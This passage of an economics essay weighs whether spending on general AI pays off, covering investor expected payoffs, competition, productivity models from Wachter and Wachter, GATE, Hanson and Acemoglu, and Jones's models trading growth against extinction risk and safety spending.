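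Developers also have less freedom to cut costs than their yearly accounts suggest. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that in September Anthropic's prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments that the company largely could not cancel. The total has since reached $900.9 billion. Anthropic will still owe most of this money if its sales disappoint.

### A small chance of a very large prize

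Investors who want general AI may not care whether today's products earn back the cost of today's chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed an extreme version of this attitude at Stanford University in 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, quotes him as saying "I don't care, I genuinely don't" about whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could find a way to pay the bills. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would lose about $44 billion a year, close to the top of his range.

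Altman put no value on the prize. Without one, his reasoning would justify a loss of $5 trillion a year as easily as one of $50 billion. An investor can make the argument testable by writing it as a product:

expected payoff = probability × value × share the investor keeps

In OpenAI's projected programme, for example, the $67 billion spent by the end of 2026 cannot be recovered, so only the remaining $410 billion or so matters to investors' decisions. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030 and discounted at 10 per cent a year, it is equivalent to about $325 billion today. If success raised world output by $5 trillion a year, or about 4 per cent, from 2031 onwards, the gain would be worth about $34 trillion today at the same discount rate.

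| Chance that the company succeeds | Share its investors keep | Expected payoff today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $1.7 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | $340 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $68 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $34 billion |

A one-in-ten chance of keeping a tenth of the gains barely covers the cost. The argument works for a moderate chance of very large gains, but a very small chance would require far larger gains or an unusually large share of them. Sales during development would reduce the amount investors have to put in, while new shareholders would dilute the existing ones' share.

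The probability has to be the chance that this company wins the prize. Suppose there is an even chance that someone builds general AI by 2030, and five equally good developers are competing for a prize that only one can win. Each then has a 10 per cent chance. Investors in each might believe that theirs has a 40 per cent chance, but those five chances add up to 200 per cent. Wachter and Wachter cite 1980 work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz showing that such races lead companies to spend more in total than they would if they cooperated.

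Timing matters almost as much, because a five-year delay cuts the present value of the payoff by 38 per cent and roughly doubles the remaining cost. Investors can limit their losses by funding the work in stages and stopping if progress stalls, which makes the investment better than it looks in the table. Contracts that a company cannot cancel remove much of that advantage.

Estimates of AI's potential economic value are easy to inflate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a data centre full of AI systems more capable than Nobel prize winners. Wachter and Wachter treat this as equivalent to 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in all. But that many new workers would presumably push down the price of their work, so multiplying by today's average output per worker overstates the value. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX claims an AI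 market of $26.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion is one organisation's estimate of the entire digital economy. Almost all of that money already goes to other companies, and much of it pays their costs.

### Whether competition passes the gains to customers

The investor's share is the most doubtful of the three factors. Sequoia Capital compares computing with air travel, where fixed costs are high and an extra customer costs little. Unless a few companies dominate such an industry, competition usually lowers prices until they barely cover the cost of serving one more customer, leaving nothing to repay the original investment. Railway owners could at least charge more where no rival had laid track, but many early railway investors still lost their money.

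AI prices have followed this pattern so far: the cost of achieving a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American ones. Chicago Booth lists this among the events that could weaken demand for paid AI. Customers who can use a free model of similar quality have little reason to pay a developer enough to recover its research costs.

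However, customers have spent more in total as prices fell, and many pay extra for the best model. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter, which is consistent with some power over its prices. Whether the company is profitable depends on which costs one counts. Anthropic told investors in October that it had made an adjusted profit in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), but its later accounts show an operating loss of $0.6 billion. A developer whose advantage lasts only a few months also has to keep paying for new models to defend its margin.

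The probability of success and the share kept also tend to move in opposite directions. If general AI needs only more chips and known methods, each developer is more likely to build it, but so are its rivals. If it depends on a secret idea, the winner might keep a large share, but any one company is less likely to find the idea. An investor who combines the high probability from the first case with the high share from the second is assuming two conditions that probably won't occur together.

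These odds apply to the whole industry. J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that individual companies can do very well even if AI investment as a whole disappoints, and that there will be losers even if it succeeds. That is a reason to own shares in several developers. But a diversified investor still bears the cost of competition between them, because they fund the losers as well as the winner.

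### The growth that investors are counting on

In a paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending. They assume that companies expect their investment to earn its required return and no more.

The five companies' capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending merely replaced what wore out, they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend an estimated $2,452 billion. In the model, the ideal amount of equipment rises in step with productivity, and the companies must also replace what wears out for three more years:

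productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7

The required return cancels out of this formula because it affects the ideal amount of equipment equally before and after the jump. The result does depend on a provisional figure of $1,090 billion for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. Counting spending only through 2026 lowers the multiple to about 2.0.

A 2.7-fold increase would raise the AI sector's yearly output from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion and add about 5 per cent to American GDP by 2030. The extra $1.5 trillion is more than ten times the current yearly sales of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The mortgage method gives a similar figure, since $2.452 trillion of five-year assets would need $1.3 trillion in yearly sales at a 50 per cent margin.

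Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average of these outcomes is about 26 per cent, but it relies on 50 per cent chances that were assumed in order to represent maximum uncertainty. Only the 5 per cent figure comes from the investment data, and even that is far higher than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate. Based on the tasks AI can do, he estimated that AI would raise productivity across the whole economy by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, much of the spending will not earn its required return.

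The calculation measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter suggest that the spending could be a bubble like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. To account for such a race, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The multiples range from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so every company is acting as if AI had become at least twice as productive. This shows that the optimism is widespread, but companies that copy one another can all make the same mistake. The calculation could also understate what managers believe, if caution leads them to invest less than they privately think is justified.

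The model assumes that investors earn only the return they require, so growth of 5 per cent would not make them rich. It also assumes that the owners of the equipment receive a third of what the AI sector produces. If competition cut that share to a quarter, the same equipment would have to produce a third more for the owners to break even.

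## Testing whether the spending is worth it to society

Competition could cause AI investors heavy losses and still make everyone else richer. When a developer has to cut its prices, its customers gain what its shareholders lose, so the country as a whole is no poorer. A calculation for society therefore counts everyone's gains and harms, including harm to people who neither buy nor sell AI.

Spending that isn't worth it to investors can still be worth it to society, because society receives all the gains. In the example above, investors kept only a tenth of the gains, so a 1 per cent chance of a $34 trillion success was far too small to justify the $325 billion cost. Society's expected payoff is $340 billion, slightly more than the cost.

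A small chance of catastrophe can change the answer back. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, a 1 per cent chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A one-in-7,000 chance is an expected loss of $480 billion, the cost of OpenAI's whole programme.

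### Epoch AI's case for spending trillions

Epoch AI's GATE model estimates how much the world should invest in AI, setting aside who would pay. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), links investment to output in three stages.

In the model's first stage, investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. Each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better hardware helps only newly installed chips, while better software helps all chips, a distinction Ben Golub praises as realistic in his review of the model.

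The second stage converts computing into automated work. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount each time the largest training run becomes ten times bigger:

share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (tenfold increases so far ÷ tenfold increases needed)

If AI could do 10 per cent of tasks at the start and full automation took nine tenfold increases, each increase would automate another 10 per cent of tasks.

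In the third stage, the remaining computing runs "digital workers", whose output also depends on people, machines and natural resources. Tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others. If AI did 30 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and the people who used to do them moved to the other 70 per cent, the economy's effective labour would rise only about 2.5-fold, based on a standard formula for combining tasks and GATE's default setting. It would rise nearly sixfold at 50 per cent automation and about 350-fold at 90 per cent.

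*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models an imaginary planner who chooses the AI investment that gives a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. It estimates that the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 is about a fiftieth of that.

Potlogea and Ho explain the result mainly by the value of human work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of this after full automation, so automating sooner could justify a huge investment. But if a machine takes over a job and the machine's owner collects the worker's former pay, output has not changed. Society gains only from the extra output, which is large in GATE because computing can multiply much faster than people. The model also has a single household that receives both wages and profits, so nobody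 in it can lose a job and end up poorer.

The result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. Potlogea and Ho imitated companies whose rivals copy their ideas by making the planner account for only a tenth of the true effect of research spending, and investment in 2025 barely changed. Adding an even chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks cut that investment to about 15 per cent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

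Neither change affects the most important assumption, that enough computing and research will eventually automate every task. In GATE, software can also replace manual workers without any spending on robots. In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI calls the default investment unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho consider the default growth forecast of 23 per cent for 2027 extremely unlikely. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, but say one must weigh it against the harms of AI development, which the model leaves out.

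### Hanson's economy of machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion about growth with a much simpler model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with an economy in which computers help workers but cannot replace them. Its steady growth rate is:

yearly growth = (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is general technical progress (1 per cent a year), *h* is population growth (1.5 per cent), and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 per cent, which halves them every two years). The other letters measure how much output depends on labour (*α* = 0.25), ordinary capital (*β* = 0.5) and computers (*γ* = 0.02). The formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year.

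Once computers become cheap enough to do people's jobs, α, for labour, falls from 0.25 to zero, and γ, for computers, rises by the same amount to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The supply of workers no longer depends on births, and labour gets cheaper as quickly as computers do.

Most of the jump depends on prices continuing to fall. If prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give about 12 per cent. Hanson also assumes that investors can produce any number of machines instantly. He cited a projection of historical trends with a median estimate of around 2025 for the start of such rapid growth, though with large uncertainty, and it has not begun.

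On either model, a $480 billion programme would be, in Good's phrase, "cheap at the price". But in Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People's incomes can still rise quickly if they own a steady share of the machines, so the outcome for someone with no savings depends on how a country distributes ownership. If customers still want people to provide some services, wages can rise with the economy, which then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

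### The low estimates and the evidence since

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, rounded to 0.7 above, comes from a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses existing studies of what AI could do to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The gain is the percentage saved on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy. For example, saving 13 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy raises productivity by 0.65 per cent. In June 2026 Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.55 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

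Economists disagree mainly about the inputs to the formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and reached a very different answer because they chose different inputs. General AI would change the inputs far more. If it affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give 25 per cent. Acemoglu's number is therefore better read as a forecast that AI will not do most work within ten years than as an estimate of what general AI would be worth.

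So far the economic data are closer to his view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds only small effects on productivity. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour grew 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent within that quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

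Some economists expect very capable AI but doubt that it will cause explosive growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI's abilities are already rising rapidly, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, likewise emphasise "weak links", the tasks that hold back an economy when everything around them improves.

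The table shows what these views imply for American output after ten years, compared with growth of 2 per cent a year and scaled to today's $32 trillion economy.

| Forecast | Extra output a year after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 0.55% in total | $0.2 trillion |
| Moll and Imas, 4–5% growth a year | $7–11 trillion |
| 10% growth a year | $36 trillion |

Even the lowest forecast, Acemoglu's, predicts a gain that would roughly cover the current cost of general AI research. If that gain built up evenly over ten years and then lasted, it would be worth about $1.1 trillion today at a 10 per cent discount rate. Ten years of research and training at the 2026 rate of $85–150 billion a year, discounted the same way, would cost $540–950 billion, excluding salaries. The margin is thin, and much of the gain may come from models that already exist. Society therefore has little reason to let research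 spending keep growing if Acemoglu is right. If Moll and Imas are right, spending could grow many times over and still pay for itself, provided that AI caused the extra economic growth.

### What else the money could buy

A project can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. For example, giving the US National Institutes of Health the money spent on general AI research would roughly triple or quadruple its budget.

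At $10 million a life, an extra $100 billion a year for medical research would break even if it eventually saved 10,000 American lives for each year of spending. About three million Americans die each year, so 10,000 lives is one death in 300. General AI would have to produce benefits worth more than this to be the better investment. It might do so partly by speeding up medical research.

Medicine could not use so much money at once, because training scientists and running trials takes years. More importantly, private companies are not choosing between data centres and medical research. If Amazon built less, most of the savings would go to its shareholders or other businesses. Governments do face that choice. A national AI project at $244 billion a year would cost five times as much as the National Institutes of Health. At the same value of life, it would have to do as much good as saving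 24,400 people a year to justify its cost.

### Weighing growth against catastrophe

In Jones's models of catastrophic risk, the cost of building AI does not appear at all, because it is tiny compared with what people could gain or lose. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until:

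value of a year of life = g ÷ δ

A year of life for an average American is worth roughly $250,000, or about six years of consumption at about $40,000 a year. That number of years rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them.

With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is ten, so people should accept the risk until the value of a year of life has risen from six to ten. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people must become 55 times richer before they stop. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57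 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

The difference is so large because satisfaction has an upper limit when risk aversion is 2. On Jones's numbers, the average American already has six sevenths of that maximum, so more wealth could raise their satisfaction by at most a sixth. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side falls to five and society should stop at once, at any of the levels of risk aversion Jones tested. He chose both risks only as illustrations.

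A second model assumes that the risk of catastrophe arises only once, when people first switch the AI on. With a risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI and 341.7 units with AI and 10 per cent growth. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the future would be worth 458 units and the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent.

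| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter far more than greater wealth because they are not subject to the ceiling on how much wealth can improve well-being. For anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or more, the argument therefore depends mainly on medicine. Jones reports that the median researcher in a survey by Grace and colleagues put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone that risk-averse would find those odds acceptable if AI doubled lifespans, but too high if it only made people richer.

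Giving future generations more weight strengthens both conclusions. Without medical gains, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would eliminate all future generations. If lifespans double, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer.

Jones compares using AI with giving it up, but society could also wait and make it safer. He acknowledges that a delay may be best while the risk can still fall. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends his model, adds the option of a pause. After a coding error was corrected in 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and would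 accept less risk than the table allows.

### Rival projects and proposals to ban

GATE's planner never pays for the same experiment twice, while real developers often do. Whether this duplication is wasteful depends on how different their methods are. If five developers try independent approaches, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 per cent. The fifth developer costs about $325 billion and adds 7.5 percentage points to that chance, which is worth about $2.5 trillion if success is worth $34 trillion. If all five use the same method and it either works or fails for everyone, the fifth adds almost nothing except speed.

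In the $34 trillion example, a one-year delay would cost about $3 trillion. By the agencies' value of life, cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in a thousand is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone. A year of extra testing that reduced the risk by that much would therefore be worth the delay. A developer in a race may skip the testing anyway, because it would lose its lead while most of the safety benefits would go to other people.

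Under Jones's first formula, stopping altogether is best when the yearly risk exceeds a sixth of the growth rate. That threshold is 1.7 per cent if AI brings 10 per cent growth and 0.8 per cent if it brings 5 per cent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Superintelligence goes beyond matching people, but the pause would probably stop much of the work on general AI as well. The bill has not become law.

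A national ban is worth less if rivals abroad continue, as its opponents usually say they would. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 per cent if everyone continues and 4 per cent if only American developers stop. The ban then removes one percentage point of risk instead of five. That reduction is still worth $34 trillion to Americans, so the case for a ban is weaker but still holds. The case would fail if American restraint hardly changed the risk, or increased it by giving the lead to less careful developers. An agreement that bound the main rivals would avoid the problem, but governments would need a way to check compliance.

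The same reasoning applies to a single investor or foundation. If other funders replace four fifths of the money it withdraws, the withdrawal reduces both benefits and harms by only a fifth as much as it would if nobody replaced the money. A harmful investment is still harmful if someone else would have made it, but refusing to make it prevents less harm.

Each conclusion about spending therefore depends on a different set of assumptions:

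| Conclusion | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | Who receives the gains | Effect of one funder's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend trillions a year | High, if enough computing can automate every task | Close to zero | Everyone, through wages or ownership | Delays the benefits |
| Hold research near its 2026 level | Low within ten years | Close to zero | Matters less, because the gains are small | Small |
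| Continue despite a risk of several per cent | High, including large medical gains | Below about 25–30 per cent | Most people live much longer | Small if rivals replace it |
| Stop or ban | Any | Above a sixth of the growth rate each year | Matters less than survival | Large enough to lower the risk |

Workers' share of output gives some reason for concern about who receives the gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their share of American business output, excluding farms, at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI is probably not the main cause, since its measured effects on the economy are still small. But if the share keeps falling, rapid growth would do less for people who live on wages.

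### How much to spend on safety

If development continues, society can still pay to make it safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones gives a simple rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

He suggests cautious values of 1 per cent for the risk, 180 years of consumption for the value of a person's remaining life, and 0.01 for effectiveness, which means that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size. These values give an answer of 1.8 per cent.

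In his full model, Jones assumes that spending can lower a 1 per cent risk to 0.5 per cent at most, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

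These amounts look too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Yet by his figures, people would give up only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the avoidable risk, and the spending removes two thirds of it. The model appears to count the lost consumption as if it lasted one year instead of ten.

Counting all ten years cuts the spending implied by the simple rule to about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, or some $60 billion for the United States. In the full model, safety spending is no longer worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk. It becomes worthwhile at about 2.4 per cent, and the best amount is about 8 per cent of GDP at a 5 per cent risk and 16 per cent at a 10 per cent risk. Jones's recommendations of large spending therefore still hold for someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' risk estimates, but not for someone who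 thinks the risk is 1 per cent.

Eight per cent of American GDP is about $2.6 trillion a year, at least 17 times what the five leading developers spend on general AI research and training. Nobody knows how to spend that much usefully on safety, so a smaller budget is a more practical test. Counting only American lives, spending a tenth of the research budget, about $10 billion a year, would pay for itself if each year's spending cut the chance of extinction by at least one in 340,000. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, it would meet that threshold if the risk is 5 per cent, when it would cut the chance by about one in 185,000, but not if the risk is 1 per cent, when the cut would be one in 900,000. The first billions may well achieve more than these assumptions imply, because researchers can start with the most promising work.

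Developers are unlikely to spend the right amount on safety voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only a small part of the benefit. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. A 2 per cent tax on the hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 would raise about $10 billion.
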